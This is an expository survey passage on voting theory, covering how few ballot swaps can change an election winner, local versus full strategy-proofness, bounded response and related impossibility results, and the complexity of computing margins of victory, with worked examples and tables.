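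### Some winner is always one swap from losing

A much simpler argument shows that every resolute rule that is not constant has fragile winners. Such a rule elects different winners at some two profiles, P and Q. We can turn P into Q one adjacent swap at a time. On each ballot in turn, we move the candidate ranked first in Q to the top, then the candidate ranked second in Q to second place, and so on. Since P and Q have different winners, at least one of these swaps changes the winner. The winners just before and just after that swap both have a robustness radius of 1.

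The walk needs no assumption about the number of candidates, and it works for dictatorships too. Strategy-proofness does not indicate how robust a rule's winners are. A dictatorship is strategy-proof, but if the dictator can elect anyone, swapping the first two names on the dictator's ballot changes the winner in every profile, so the radius is always 1, the minimum. Borda is manipulable by the theorem, but its radius can be large. If 100 voters all rank a, b, c, then a leads b by 200 points to 100. One swap closes the gap by at most 2 points, so it takes 50 swaps to produce a tie.

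Only a constant rule avoids fragile winners altogether. Under a weaker requirement, bounded response, a small change in the votes can change the result only a little.

### Which swaps a voter can exploit

The walk shows that some swap changes the winner, but not that any voter would want to make it. To see when one would, suppose that a voter's ballot B ranks x directly above y, that B′ is the same ballot with x and y swapped, and that replacing B with B′ changes the winner when all other ballots stay the same. Either ballot could be the honest one, so the voter could lie by submitting B′ when B is honest or B when B′ is honest.

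| Winner under B | Winner under B′ | Honest ballot B, voter submits B′ | Honest ballot B′, voter submits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | loses | loses |
| y | x | gains | gains |
| p | q, where p and q are not just x and y | gains if B ranks q above p | gains if B ranks p above q |

In the first row, the voter always gets whichever of the two candidates they rank higher, so neither lie helps. In the second row, y loses by moving up, as happens under a rule that elects the candidate with the fewest first places in a two-candidate race. In the last row, at least one of p and q is a third candidate. Since the swap only changes the order of x and y, both ballots rank p and q in the same order. If they rank q higher, a voter whose honest ballot is B gains by submitting B′, and if they rank p higher, a voter whose honest ballot is B′ gains by submitting B. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) prove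 the same fact as a lemma in *The Geometry of Manipulation*.

Whenever a swap changes the winner, either the win passes from the candidate who moved down to the candidate who moved up, or the swap is a profitable lie in at least one direction. Under a strategy-proof rule, one swap can therefore unseat a winner only by exchanging the winner with the candidate directly below, who then wins.

Both kinds of change can occur in the same small election. Two voters use Borda, with ties broken in favour of x. The first ranks y, x, z and the second ranks x, y, z. Both x and y have 3 points, so x wins. There are four possible swaps:

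| Swap | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter swaps y and x | 4 | 2 | 0 | x |
| First voter swaps x and z | 2 | 3 | 1 | y |
| Second voter swaps x and y | 2 | 4 | 0 | y |
| Second voter swaps y and z | 3 | 2 | 1 | x |

Two of the four swaps unseat x and make y the winner. In one, the second voter puts y above x, which they have no reason to do on purpose because they prefer x. In the other, the first voter swaps x and z to report y, z, x. This voter ranks y above x on both ballots, so they gain by pretending to prefer z to x. A voter who honestly ranks y, z, x would not gain from the reverse swap, which would change the winner from y to x.

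### Small lies and large lies

A rule is locally strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by a single adjacent swap. In other words, every change of winner caused by a swap is of the kind in the first row. Full strategy-proofness seems much stronger because it also rules out gains from larger lies.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid large lies. *Local-global equivalence in voting models* (Kumar, Roy and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. About 20% told the most profitable lie, 39% were honest and the rest told less profitable lies. *A sufficient condition for the equivalence of strategy-proofness and nonmanipulability by preferences* (Sato, 2013) examines whether this reluctance makes it easier to design a voting rule that nobody can manipulate. It doesn't if voters may submit any ranking,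 because every locally strategy-proof rule is then fully strategy-proof. *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* (Carroll, 2011) proves this independently, including for rules that use chance.

For rules without chance, there is a short proof. Suppose that a rule is locally strategy-proof, so that a swap can only pass the win from the candidate who moved down to the one who moved up. Suppose also that a voter with honest ballot H gets the winner a, but could get b, whom they prefer, by submitting a lie L. Keep the other ballots fixed and turn L into H in three stages:

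1. Move b up to the top of L, one place at a time. A candidate who moves up can't lose, so b still wins.
2. Put the other candidates in the order they have in H. These swaps don't move b, so b still wins.
3. Move b down to its place in H. Each swap exchanges b with some candidate d whom H ranks above b, and either b keeps winning or d wins. If d wins, the remaining swaps don't move d, so d stays the winner.

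The ballot is now H, and the winner is either b or someone H ranks above b. But a wins under H, and H ranks a below b. This is a contradiction, so the lie L cannot exist.

Together with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this gives a sharper result than the walk does. Every resolute rule with at least three possible winners and no dictator has a profile in which some voter can get a winner they prefer by making a single adjacent swap, so the winner at that profile has radius 1.

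The small profitable lie may be in a different profile from the large one. In the three-voter Borda election from earlier, the first voter's lie takes four swaps, each moving w down one place. These lower w's total from 14 to 13, 12, 11 and 10, while b stays at 11. If ties go to w, the winner changes only at the fourth swap, which exchanges w and f. If the first voter's honest ballot were b, c, d, e, w, f, that swap alone would be a profitable lie. The first voter's actual honest ballot is different, so the lie needs all four swaps.

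Carroll draws two practical consequences. First, if a rule is manipulable, organisers can't ensure that every voter is honest just by detecting and punishing reports far from voters' true preferences. Second, when a rule such as STV is computationally hard to manipulate, that hardness doesn't protect every election held under it. A voter can try each of the m − 1 adjacent swaps on their ballot and work out the winner each time, which is quick if the rule is quick to compute, and in some elections one of these swaps will succeed.

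### When some rankings are impossible

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't carry over to elections in which all voters' rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when candidates stand on a line from left to right and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters, the rule that elects the median of the voters' favourites is then strategy-proof and has no dictator.

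Fragile winners remain, because the walk only requires that swaps connect all the permitted rankings. Suppose three voters' favourites are the left, centre and right candidates respectively, and the centre candidate wins. If the second voter instead ranks right above centre, the favourites become left, right and right, and the right candidate wins. This one swap changes the winner, but no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking.

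Carroll and Sato both found that local strategy-proofness still implies full strategy-proofness when all single-peaked rankings are possible. Carroll also proved this for certain sequences of rankings in which each ranking differs from the one before by a single swap and no two candidates swap back.

Kumar and colleagues worked out exactly when the equivalence holds. Their condition uses a graph in which each permitted ranking is a point, and a line joins two points if a voter with one ranking could pretend to have the other. The equivalence holds if and only if, for any two permitted rankings P and P′ and any candidate a, there is a route from P to P′ on which a changes places at most once with each candidate whom P ranks below a. A computer can check this in polynomial time.

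One of their examples shows how the equivalence fails. It has five permitted rankings, and two candidates who never move are left out here. With the other voters' ballots fixed, suppose that the rule works as follows:

| Ranking | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1: a, b, v, w, u | a |
| 2: b, a, v, w, u | b |
| 3: b, a, v, u, w | b |
| 4: b, a, u, v, w | b |
| 5: a, b, u, v, w | b |

Each ranking differs from the next by one swap. The winner is a under ranking 1 and b under rankings 2 to 5. Going from ranking 1 to ranking 2 moves a down and b up, so no single swap is a profitable lie. But a voter whose honest ranking is ranking 5 prefers a to b, and can make a win by submitting ranking 1. The only route between rankings 1 and 5 swaps a and b twice. Permitting a sixth ranking, a, b, v, u, w, opens a route on which a and b never change places, and the equivalence holds again.

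*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) gives an extreme case. Four candidates are placed around a circle, and the only permitted rankings are the eight that start at one of them and go round in either direction. No two of these rankings differ by a single swap of adjacent candidates, so every rule is locally strategy-proof because nobody can tell a small lie. Yet any fully strategy-proof rule that elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first must still be a dictatorship. The walk also fails, because every swap leads to a ranking that is not permitted.

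The equivalence can also fail when voters decide several issues at once. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a pool and whether to build a library, and no voter's opinion on either project depends on whether the other goes ahead. There are four outcomes and eight possible rankings. A voter who changes their mind about the pool must reverse two pairs of outcomes: pool versus no pool with the library, and pool versus no pool without it. Doing this one adjacent swap at a time means passing through a ranking that isn't among the eight, so adjacent swaps connect the rankings only in four separate pairs. Kumar and colleagues restored the equivalence by also counting a change of mind on one issue as a small lie.

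Panda and colleagues also asked when local strategy-proofness is enough to force a dictatorship. They found a necessary condition, which concerns the rankings that can be reached from any permitted ranking by swaps that keep the same candidate on top. From the rankings reached this way, it must be possible to bring at least two different candidates to the top with one more swap. The set of all rankings meets this condition. Single-peaked rankings don't, because when the leftmost candidate is on top, only their neighbour can replace them. Panda and colleagues proved that the condition is also sufficient if every rule of this kind depends only on the voters' first choices, but whether that assumption is needed remains open.

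### Lies that work in only one direction

The analysis of a swap considered lies in both directions, from B to B′ and from B′ to B, but some lies may be available in only one. For example, a voter might be willing to move a strong rival to the bottom of the ballot but not to move that candidate back up. Kumar and Roy (2025), in *On the Equivalence of Strategy-proofness and Directed Local Strategy-proofness under Preference Extensions*, call a rule locally strategy-proof if no voter gains by any lie on a given list, which may include a lie without its reverse.

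A push-up is a lie that moves one candidate to the top of the ballot, and a push-down is a lie that moves one to the bottom. Both keep the other candidates in order. The first voter's lie in the three-voter Borda election is a push-down of w. Suppose that voters may submit any ranking of m ≥ 3 candidates and the rule elects one of them. If no voter can gain by a single push-up or push-down, the rule is strategy-proof. A check that uses only push-ups must cover every lie made of up to two of them. A check that uses only push-downs must cover every lie made of up to m − 1 of them, which means every possible lie, because a voter can reach any ranking in m − 1 push-downs.

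*The Local-global Equivalence on General Networks* also characterises when local strategy-proofness implies full strategy-proofness for one-way lies. Kumar and Roy's version also covers rules that elect a set of candidates. If voters compare sets by their best members first, the equivalence for adjacent swaps still holds when all rankings are possible, but fails when rankings must be single-peaked.

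### How many profiles are fragile, and how many are manipulable

The results so far guarantee only that at least one fragile profile and one manipulable profile exist. A rule might have so few that they hardly matter. Most work on how many there are assumes impartial culture, in which each voter's ranking is independent of the others and every ranking is equally likely.

The walk gives a count of fragile profiles. Take a resolute rule that treats all candidates alike, which makes it neutral, and draw two profiles at random. They have different winners with probability 1 − 1/m. The walk between them takes n·m(m−1)/4 swaps on average, since each pair of candidates is in opposite order on half of the ballots. By symmetry, each profile along the way is equally likely to be any profile. If a fraction β of all profiles have a winner whom one swap would unseat, the walk meets on average β·n·m(m−1)/4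 of them. This must be at least 1 − 1/m, because the walk meets at least one whenever the winner changes. Therefore

β ≥ 4/(n·m²).

With 100 voters and four candidates, at least one profile in 400 has a winner with radius 1, whichever neutral rule the voters use.

A similar bound for manipulation is much harder to prove. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan proved the first, for three candidates, in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011). If a randomly chosen voter replaces their ballot with a random one, the chance that this helps the voter falls no faster than 1/n as the number of voters n grows, unless the rule is close to being a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. With three candidates, a voter can try all six possible ballots, so the result did not address whether computational difficulty can protect an election from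 manipulation.

Isaksson and colleagues extended it to neutral rules with four or more candidates. Let ε be the distance from the rule to the nearest dictatorship, meaning the fraction of profiles in which the winner would have to change to make the rule dictatorial. The probability that some voter can manipulate a random profile is then at least

10⁻⁴ · ε² · n⁻³ · m⁻³⁰.

The proof uses a graph in which each point is a profile, coloured by its winner. There are long borders between the profiles that elect a and those that elect b, and between those that elect c and those that elect d. Any path of the right kind from one border to the other must either contain a manipulable profile or pass a place where at least three colours meet. Near such a place, only two voters and three candidates matter, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to this smaller election and produces a manipulable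 profile. The proof then shows that the paths don't all lead to the same few manipulable profiles.

The neutrality assumption is a limitation. The two-voter Borda example broke ties in favour of x, so it was not neutral. For some numbers of voters and candidates, no resolute rule that treats all voters alike can be neutral, because it has to break some ties in one candidate's favour. Mossel and Rácz add that a ballot may list a candidate who can't win, as in the 2010 New York State Senate elections, when a dead man received 828 votes.

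They proved the result without neutrality and for any number of candidates from three. Here ε is the distance to the nearest strategy-proof rule, and the probability that a random profile is manipulable is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · m¹⁶⁶).

The bounds in this theorem and in that of Isaksson and colleagues hold even if we count only lies that reorder at most four adjacent candidates on one ballot. Such a lie takes at most six adjacent swaps, so every profile counted this way has a winner with a margin of victory of 1 and a radius of at most 6.

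### What the bounds mean in practice

These results matter most for the idea that computational difficulty could protect elections from manipulation. A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate because of a few hard cases, but the bounds show that manipulable profiles can't become exponentially rare as the numbers of voters and candidates grow, unless the rule is close to a strategy-proof one. A simple random search can also find manipulations. Isaksson and colleagues show that if a random voter in a random profile randomly reorders four neighbouring candidates under a neutral rule, the lie succeeds with probability at least 10⁻⁹ · ε² · n⁻⁴ · m⁻³⁴. For a fixed ε, the expected number of random profiles needed to find a manipulation this way is therefore polynomial in n and m.

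These bounds are useless for estimating how often real voters could manipulate an election. With 100 voters and four candidates, the neutral bound is below 10⁻²⁸ even if ε is 1, its largest conceivable value. The bound without neutrality is about 10⁻²⁷³, but the election has only about 10¹³⁸ profiles, so the bound guarantees less than one manipulable profile. This is weaker than the original theorem, which guarantees at least one. Mossel and Rácz say that their bound is not tight and that they didn't try to optimise it. They aimed for polynomial growth, which improves on the original theorem only when the electorate is large enough.

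The comparison with β doesn't show that fragile profiles are enormously more common than manipulable ones, because the bound for manipulable profiles comes from a long argument that loses a large factor at each step, while the bound for fragile profiles comes from a short one. Simulations, such as the tests by Davies and colleagues of quick methods for manipulating Borda elections, give better evidence of how easy manipulation is in elections of ordinary size.

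The bounds also assume impartial culture. Real voters often agree with each other, and a candidate with broad support may be too far ahead for any one ballot to matter. Even under impartial culture, no bound of this kind could stay constant as the number of voters n grows, because a single voter's chance of affecting the result must fall. Isaksson and colleagues illustrate this with plurality, under which a voter can manipulate only if the leading candidates are tied or nearly so. Ties become rarer with more voters, at a rate that depends on the rule.

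## Can a voting rule be insensitive to small changes?

Unless a voting rule is constant, the winner of some election has a radius of 1, so no useful rule keeps its winner after every small change in the votes. A weaker requirement is that a small change in the votes changes the result only a little. Economists have formalized this idea as several conditions on voting rules, none of which involves lying or incentives. The conditions use different definitions of "small", and most are very hard to satisfy.

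### Bounded response

Muto and Sato (2016), in *An impossibility under bounded response of social choice functions*, consider a voter who makes a small error or wavers between two similar rankings. A resolute rule has bounded response if, whenever one voter swaps two adjacent candidates, the winner either stays the same or changes to a candidate directly above or below the old winner on that voter's original ballot. The new winner can therefore be at most one place worse in that voter's original ranking. The condition ignores other voters' rankings, so the new winner may be everybody else's last choice.

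Every strategy-proof rule has bounded response. Under such a rule, a swap on a ballot can unseat the winner only by exchanging them with the candidate directly below, who then wins.

The converse fails because a voter can gain by lying under a rule with bounded response. Swapping the candidates they rank fifth and sixth may change the winner from their second choice to their first.

Borda doesn't have bounded response. In the earlier two-voter example, y wins when the first voter ranks y, z, x, but x wins if that voter swaps z and x. The swap changes the winner from the alternative the voter originally ranked first to the one they ranked last.

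Muto and Sato proved that with at least two voters, at least three candidates and all rankings allowed, only dictatorships satisfy both bounded response and efficiency. A rule is efficient if it never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. Strategy-proofness implies bounded response, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows from this result, which does not itself assume that voters can never gain by lying.

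### Why bounded response forces a dictatorship

The proof uses a weaker condition called same-sidedness. A swap divides the ballot into the candidates above the swapped pair, the pair itself and the candidates below it, and same-sidedness requires the new winner to be in the same part as the old one. Bounded response implies this. If the winner changed from the candidate just above the pair to the pair's original upper member, the swap would leave the new winner two places below the old one. Undoing the swap would then move the win two places, which bounded response forbids. The same reasoning applies to the candidate just below the pair.

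The opening steps follow a proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by the economist Philip Reny:

1. Every voter ranks x first, z second and y third, so x wins by efficiency. The voters then swap x and z one at a time. Only x or z can win, because everyone prefers them to the rest, and z must win once everyone has swapped. At some voter's swap the win passes from x to z. Call this voter the pivot.
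2. More swaps among x, y and z lead to a profile in which the pivot ranks x first and y second, and everyone else ranks y first. Same-sidedness and efficiency together imply that x wins there.
3. On every ballot except the pivot's, x moves down to last place. Everyone prefers y to all candidates except possibly x, so only x or y can win. Each swap exchanges x with some candidate other than y, and same-sidedness keeps the win within that pair. So x still wins.

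The pivot now gets their favourite although everyone else ranks it last. Two longer arguments show that x keeps winning when y moves down the other ballots and when x moves back up them. For a strategy-proof rule these steps are immediate, because moving the winner up a ballot can't make it lose. Bounded response doesn't guarantee this, so these steps take most of the work in the proof.

So for each ballot, there is a voter whose first choice wins whenever they submit it. This must be the same voter for all ballots. If one voter had this power with a ballot that ranks x first and another had it with a ballot that ranks y first, x and y would both have to win when the two voters submitted those ballots.

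### Ways around the theorem

Efficiency does real work in the theorem. Unanimity, which only requires a rule to elect a candidate whom every voter ranks first, isn't enough. Muto and Sato show this with a rule for three voters and four candidates:

- If all three voters have the same favourite, that candidate wins.
- If exactly two voters share a favourite, the third voter's favourite wins.
- If the three favourites are all different, the remaining candidate wins.

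This rule has bounded response. Suppose two voters rank a first and the third ranks b first, so b wins. If one of the first two voters has the ballot a, c, b, d and swaps a and c, the first choices become c, a and b, and d wins. The old and new winners, b and d, are adjacent on that voter's ballot, as the condition requires.

But the rule is hard to defend, because it can elect a candidate whom all three voters rank last. Muto and Sato rule this out by requiring that if everyone has the same three candidates on top, in any order, one of those three must win. This again leaves only dictatorships. With two voters or with three candidates, plain unanimity already forces a dictatorship.

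How the change in the result is measured also matters. Bounded response compares the old and new winners' places on the old ballot. Muto and Sato mention an alternative that compares the old winner's place on the old ballot with the new winner's place on the new one. An efficient rule without a dictator can meet this version. One such rule elects whichever of the first voter's top two candidates the second voter prefers. Suppose the first voter ranks x, z, y and the second ranks y, x, z. The choice is between x and z, so x wins. If the first voter swaps z and y, the choice is between x and y, so y wins. On the first voter's old ballot, y is last, two places below x, but on the new ballot y is second, only one place below where x was.

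Restricting the ballots also helps. Strategy-proofness implies bounded response even when rankings must be single-peaked, because it still rules out profitable lies in either direction between two permitted ballots one swap apart. The rule that elects the median favourite is strategy-proof, so it has bounded response on these ballots, and it is also efficient. In another example from Muto and Sato, four candidates are arranged in a circle, and each voter's top two must be neighbours. Any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is then a dictatorship, but with three voters there is an efficient rule with bounded response. It elects the candidate who is the favourite of at least two voters, or the middle one of the three favourites if they are all different.

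### Other definitions of a small change

Campbell, Kelly and Qi (2018), in *A stability property in social choice theory*, call a rule stable if, whenever a voter swaps the winner x with the candidate y directly below, the new winner is x or y. The condition applies only to this kind of swap. Bounded response implies stability, because same-sidedness ensures that the new winner is one of the two swapped candidates.

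Plurality is stable as long as there are no ties. A swap takes one first place from x and gives it to y, so a third candidate who was behind x can at most tie with x. With ties, plurality can be unstable. Suppose that x and z have two first places each, and ties go to x. If a voter who ranks x, y, z swaps x and y, z wins with two first places to one each for x and y. Campbell and colleagues proved that any resolute rule that agrees with plurality whenever plurality has a single winner must be unstable at some profile, so no method of breaking ties avoids the problem. They obtained similar results for Borda, maximin and the Condorcet winner.

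Some voting rules return a collective ranking instead of one winner. In *Bounded response of aggregated preferences*, Muto and Sato (2016) require that the smallest change in one ballot leads to the smallest possible change in the collective ranking, or to none. With four or more candidates, any rule that meets this condition and one other weak condition is a dictatorship. This result does not need the assumption in Arrow's theorem, the classic impossibility result on collective rankings, that the collective order of two candidates depends only on how voters order those two.

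In 1987 the economist Nick Baigent proposed a condition on how voting rules respond to changes in the votes. Starting from the same profile, a smaller change must move the result no further than a larger change does. The size of a change is the sum of the distances between each voter's old and new ballots, as with swap distance. Baigent proved that no rule for collective rankings can meet this condition, treat all voters alike and return the voters' ranking when they all agree.

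Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, strengthened the theorem and gave a short proof. Suppose one voter submits ballot A and another submits B. If they exchange ballots, a rule that treats voters alike returns the same result. If only the first voter changes, from A to B, the profile moves less than in the exchange, so the result can't change either. Copying another voter's ballot therefore never changes the result, and neither does reversing such a copy. The first voter can change from A to any ballot C in two such steps, by copying B and then reversing a copy from C to B. So no change by any voter ever affects the result, and the rule is constant.

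*Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?* (Huang, 2004) proves a version of Baigent's result for three or more voters that doesn't require treating voters equally, but also argues that Baigent's condition is too demanding. The condition requires that if a change in the ballots doesn't affect the result, no smaller change does either. Ordinary rules violate it because they ignore some large changes, such as two voters exchanging ballots, while responding to smaller ones. Huang suggests comparing two changes only when every voter's ballot moves less in one than in the other.

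This objection seems right. Baigent's condition requires much more than that small changes have small effects, so the impossibility it leads to is weak evidence against that idea. Bounded response is closer to the idea, so its impossibility result is stronger evidence against it.

### Voters who report intervals

*Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) gives a positive result for a simpler kind of ballot. The candidates have a fixed order from left to right, and each voter reports an interval of candidates they support, as a group choosing a time for dinner might. Lederer calls a rule robust if, when a voter drops the leftmost candidate from their interval, the winner either stays the same or changes from that candidate to the next one in the interval. The same must hold when a voter drops the rightmost candidate.

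"Robustness" here is a condition on a rule that limits how the winner can change. It doesn't require the winner to stay the same, so one voter's small change can still unseat the winner under a robust rule. It is closer to bounded response, and it implies strategy-proofness if each voter's interval contains exactly their favourite candidates and they like other candidates less the further away those candidates are.

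Several reasonable rules meet the condition. One is the endpoint-median rule, which replaces each voter with two votes, one at each end of the voter's interval, and elects the median. If three people offer 6 to 8 o'clock, 7 o'clock only, and 7 to 9 o'clock, the endpoints in order are 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and 7 o'clock wins.

This rule belongs to the family of position-threshold rules. For each candidate, a voter counts as 1 if their whole interval lies at or to the left of that candidate, 0 if it lies wholly to the right, and a fixed weight between 0 and 1 otherwise. The leftmost candidate whose average reaches a set threshold wins. Lederer proved that these are the only rules that satisfy robustness, unanimity, equal treatment of voters and two conditions on merging groups of voters.

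| Condition | Small change in the votes | Permitted change in the result | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded response | One adjacent swap | To a neighbour of the old winner on that ballot | With efficiency, a dictatorship |
| Stability | The winner swaps with the candidate directly below on one ballot | To that candidate | No tie-breaking makes plurality, Borda or maximin stable |
| Bounded response for collective rankings | One adjacent swap | The smallest change in the collective ranking | With a weak further condition and four or more candidates, a dictatorship |
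| Baigent's proximity | Any change smaller than another | No larger than the other change produces | With equal treatment of voters, a constant rule |
| Lederer's robustness | A voter drops one end of an interval | From the old end to the new end | Many reasonable rules |

### The shape of the regions that share a winner

These conditions limit what one small change can do. The graph that connects profiles one swap apart shows what can happen over several changes.

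The proof by Obraztsova and colleagues that each candidate's winning profiles are connected is short for Borda, maximin and Copeland, because under these rules a winner who moves up a ballot still wins. If a candidate wins in two profiles, one can move them to the top of every ballot in both, then rearrange the other candidates in one profile until the two match. The candidate still wins at every step. Under STV, moving a winner up can make them lose. But unless the winner is already first on every ballot, they can always move up one place on at least one ballot and still win, which is enough for the proof.

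Convexity is a stronger property. A region is convex if any two profiles in it are joined by a shortest path that stays inside it. Even plurality fails this when there are ties. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cba, so all three candidates tie. If the last two voters exchange ballots, all three still tie, and a shortest path between the two profiles takes two swaps. After the first swap, either b or c has two first places and wins alone, so a is no longer a winner.

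Obraztsova and colleagues therefore also tested a weaker version, in which the candidate must be the sole winner at both ends but may tie in between. Plurality meets it. An example with four voters and five candidates shows how Borda fails it:

| | Ballots at the start | Ballots at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b, c, d, e | c, d, a, b, e |
| Voter 2 | e, c, b, a, d | e, a, d, c, b |
| Voter 3 | e, c, d, a, b | unchanged |
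| Voter 4 | a, e, c, b, d | unchanged |

At both ends e wins with 11 points, and a and c have 10 each. On any shortest path, c has to overtake a on the first ballot, and a has to overtake c on the second. Whichever happens first, the candidate who moves up has 12 points at that moment, so e loses.

This means two counts of the same ballots could disagree about some votes but agree on the winner, while the true ballots lie between the two counts and elect someone else. Checking for this is hard in general. Obraztsova and colleagues proved that, for Borda, Copeland and maximin, it is NP-complete to decide whether some shortest path between two profiles with the same sole winner keeps that candidate among the winners.

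The profiles in which a given candidate is the Condorcet winner form a convex region, and so do those in which more than half of the voters rank a given candidate first. Under Copeland and maximin, regions are therefore non-convex only because of profiles without a Condorcet winner.

### How large can the radius be?

Bounded response and convexity don't show how far a winner can be from the edge of a region. A dictatorship has bounded response, but its winners have radius 1. Some Borda winners stay the same even after hundreds of swaps, although Borda lacks bounded response. Shiryaev and colleagues asked how large the radius can be for each rule in the best case, with n voters and m candidates.

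If a voting rule always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first, then nm/2 swaps of adjacent candidates are enough to change the winner, where n is the number of voters and m the number of candidates. Moving a rival to the top of every ballot makes that rival win. On one ballot, the swaps needed to do this for each rival separately add up to at most 1 + 2 + … + (m−1) = m(m−1)/2, so the total over all ballots is at most nm(m−1)/2. Since there are m − 1 rivals, at least one of them needs no more than nm/2 swaps. With 100 voters and ten candidates, the limit is 500 swaps. A briber who pays one unit per swap and has to set a budget before seeing the ballots never needs more than nm/2 units to unseat the winner.

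Borda comes close to this limit. Suppose c is first on every ballot, and half of the voters rank the other candidates in one order and half in the reverse order. With 100 voters and ten candidates, c has 900 points and every rival has 400. The smallest successful attack takes 410 swaps, of which 90 exchange c with the chosen rival and reduce c's lead by two points each, while the other 320 reduce it by one each. The greatest radius under Borda is therefore between 410 and 500 at this size. The formula nm/2 omits terms proportional to n or m, which can still be large with ten candidates.

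Under plurality the best arrangement again puts c first on every ballot, with the rivals sharing the second places as evenly as possible. With 100 voters and nine rivals, some rival is second on at least 12 ballots. Twelve swaps give that rival 12 first places and leave c with 88. Another 76 swaps, each moving c out of first place on another ballot, leave c with 12 as well. The total of 88 swaps equals the lower bound of Shiryaev and colleagues for an election of this size.

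For k-approval with k at least m/2, their formula is n(m−k)²/2m, again without the smaller terms. This gives 125 for 5-approval and 5 for veto, but the exact values are higher. Under veto, the greatest radius is 11. In the best arrangement, c is never last, and some rival is last on at most 11 of the 100 ballots. Moving that rival up one place on each of those ballots produces a tie. Under 5-approval, the greatest radius is between 154 and 166.

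The Condorcet rule is the difficult case. Here c loses the title as soon as some rival is ahead of c on half of the ballots. An attacker will use the ballots on which that rival is already close to c, so the best defence is to arrange the rivals so that no one is close to c on too many ballots. The construction of Shiryaev and colleagues can be worked out exactly for 102 voters and ten candidates. Put c first on every ballot and divide the nine rivals into three groups of three:

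| Group | Places below c, each on 34 ballots | Swaps needed to overtake c on 51 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 8, 9 | 34 × 1 + 17 × 8 = 170 |
| Second | 2, 6, 7 | 34 × 2 + 17 × 6 = 170 |
| Third | 3, 4, 5 | 34 × 3 + 17 × 4 = 170 |

Every rival needs exactly 170 swaps, which is mn/6. Rotating the rivals through all nine places does worse, because with 99 voters a rival needs only 140 swaps.

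Shiryaev and colleagues also proved an upper bound of about (√3 − 1)mn/4, or 0.183mn, compared with 0.167mn for the construction. They left the gap open in 2013, and it still appears to be open. The bounds also apply to Copeland, maximin and every other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. With 100 voters and ten candidates, the formulas give 167 and 183, but both figures are approximate at this size. Exact versions of the two arguments show only that the greatest radius is between 162 and 200.

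| Rule | Formula for the greatest radius | Formula with n = 100, m = 10 | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule that elects a unanimous favourite | at most nm/2 | 500 | at most 500 |
| Borda | about nm/2 | 500 | 410 to 500 |
| Condorcet | about mn/6 to (√3 − 1)mn/4 | 167 to 183 | 162 to 200 |
| 5-approval | about n(m−k)²/2m | 125 | 154 to 166 |
| Plurality | from n − 1 − n/(m−1) to n − n/(m−1), rounded down | 88 | 88 |
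| Veto | about n(m−k)²/2m, with k = m − 1 | 5 | 11 |

When there are many candidates, Borda's greatest radius is about four times that of m/2-approval and about m/2 times that of plurality. With ten candidates, the first ratio is closer to three. These ratios assume worst-case errors in the profile where each rule is most robust. When errors are random, plurality is more robust than Borda. The radius in a particular election can also be far below the maximum. For example, if a Borda winner leads the runner-up by one point and is ranked directly above the runner-up on some ballot, the radius is 1, however many voters there are.

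## How hard is it to compute how many votes must change?

The greatest radius that a voting rule allows is a poor guide to how safe a particular winner is. That has to be computed from the ballots. When changes are counted in whole ballots, the measure is the margin of victory, and how hard it is to compute depends heavily on the voting rule.

Plurality is the easiest case, since the margin is half the winner's lead, rounded up. *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Rivest, Shen and Xia, 2011) gives an example in which 10 voters rank a, b, c, 15 rank b, a, c and 4 rank c, a, b. Under plurality, b beats a by 15 votes to 10, and the margin is 3. Under STV, c drops out, c's four ballots pass to a, and b wins by 15 to 14. Changing one ballot would elect a, so the margin is 1.

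With three candidates, anyone can work out by hand how many votes must change. With many candidates, one changed ballot can alter who drops out in an early round, which can affect every later round.

### Results for eight kinds of rule

Xia worked out how hard the margin is to compute for the rules in the table below. Under Bucklin, a candidate's score is the smallest t such that more than half of the voters rank that candidate among their top t, and the lowest score wins. The middle column covers the case where k, the number of ballots that may change, is small and fixed in advance.

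| Rule | Is the margin at most k? | The same question for a fixed k | Approximation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, all other scoring rules | P | P | not needed |
| Approval | P | P | not needed |
| Bucklin | P | P | not needed |
| Plurality with runoff | P | P | not needed |
| Copeland | NP-complete | P | within a factor of about 2 log₂ m |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P | within a factor of 2 |
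| STV | NP-complete | NP-complete even for k = 1 | no factor below 2, unless P = NP |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete even for k = 1 | no factor below 2, unless P = NP |

The algorithm for scoring rules is short. Let d be the winner. For k = 1, and for each rival in turn, it does the following:

1. On every ballot, subtract the rival's points from d's points.
2. Take the k ballots with the largest differences and replace each with one that has the rival first and d last.
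3. If d is no longer the sole winner, the margin is k.

If no rival succeeds with k = 1, the algorithm tries k = 2, and so on. Suppose nine voters use Borda, and five rank the candidates d, a, c, b while four rank them b, d, a, c. Then d has 23 points, a has 14, b has 12 and c has 5.

| Rival | d's lead | Largest difference on a ballot | Lead after one change | Lead after two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
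| a | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| b | 11 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| c | 18 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The margin is 2, and b is the rival who can overtake d with two changes, although a is the runner-up. Each change cuts d's lead over a rival by d's score minus the rival's on the old ballot, plus the 3 points by which the rival beats d on the new one. No other new ballot would cut the lead by more, and the changes don't affect each other, so the best ballots to change are those where d's score exceeds the rival's by the most. The algorithm makes at most n(m − 1) such tests.

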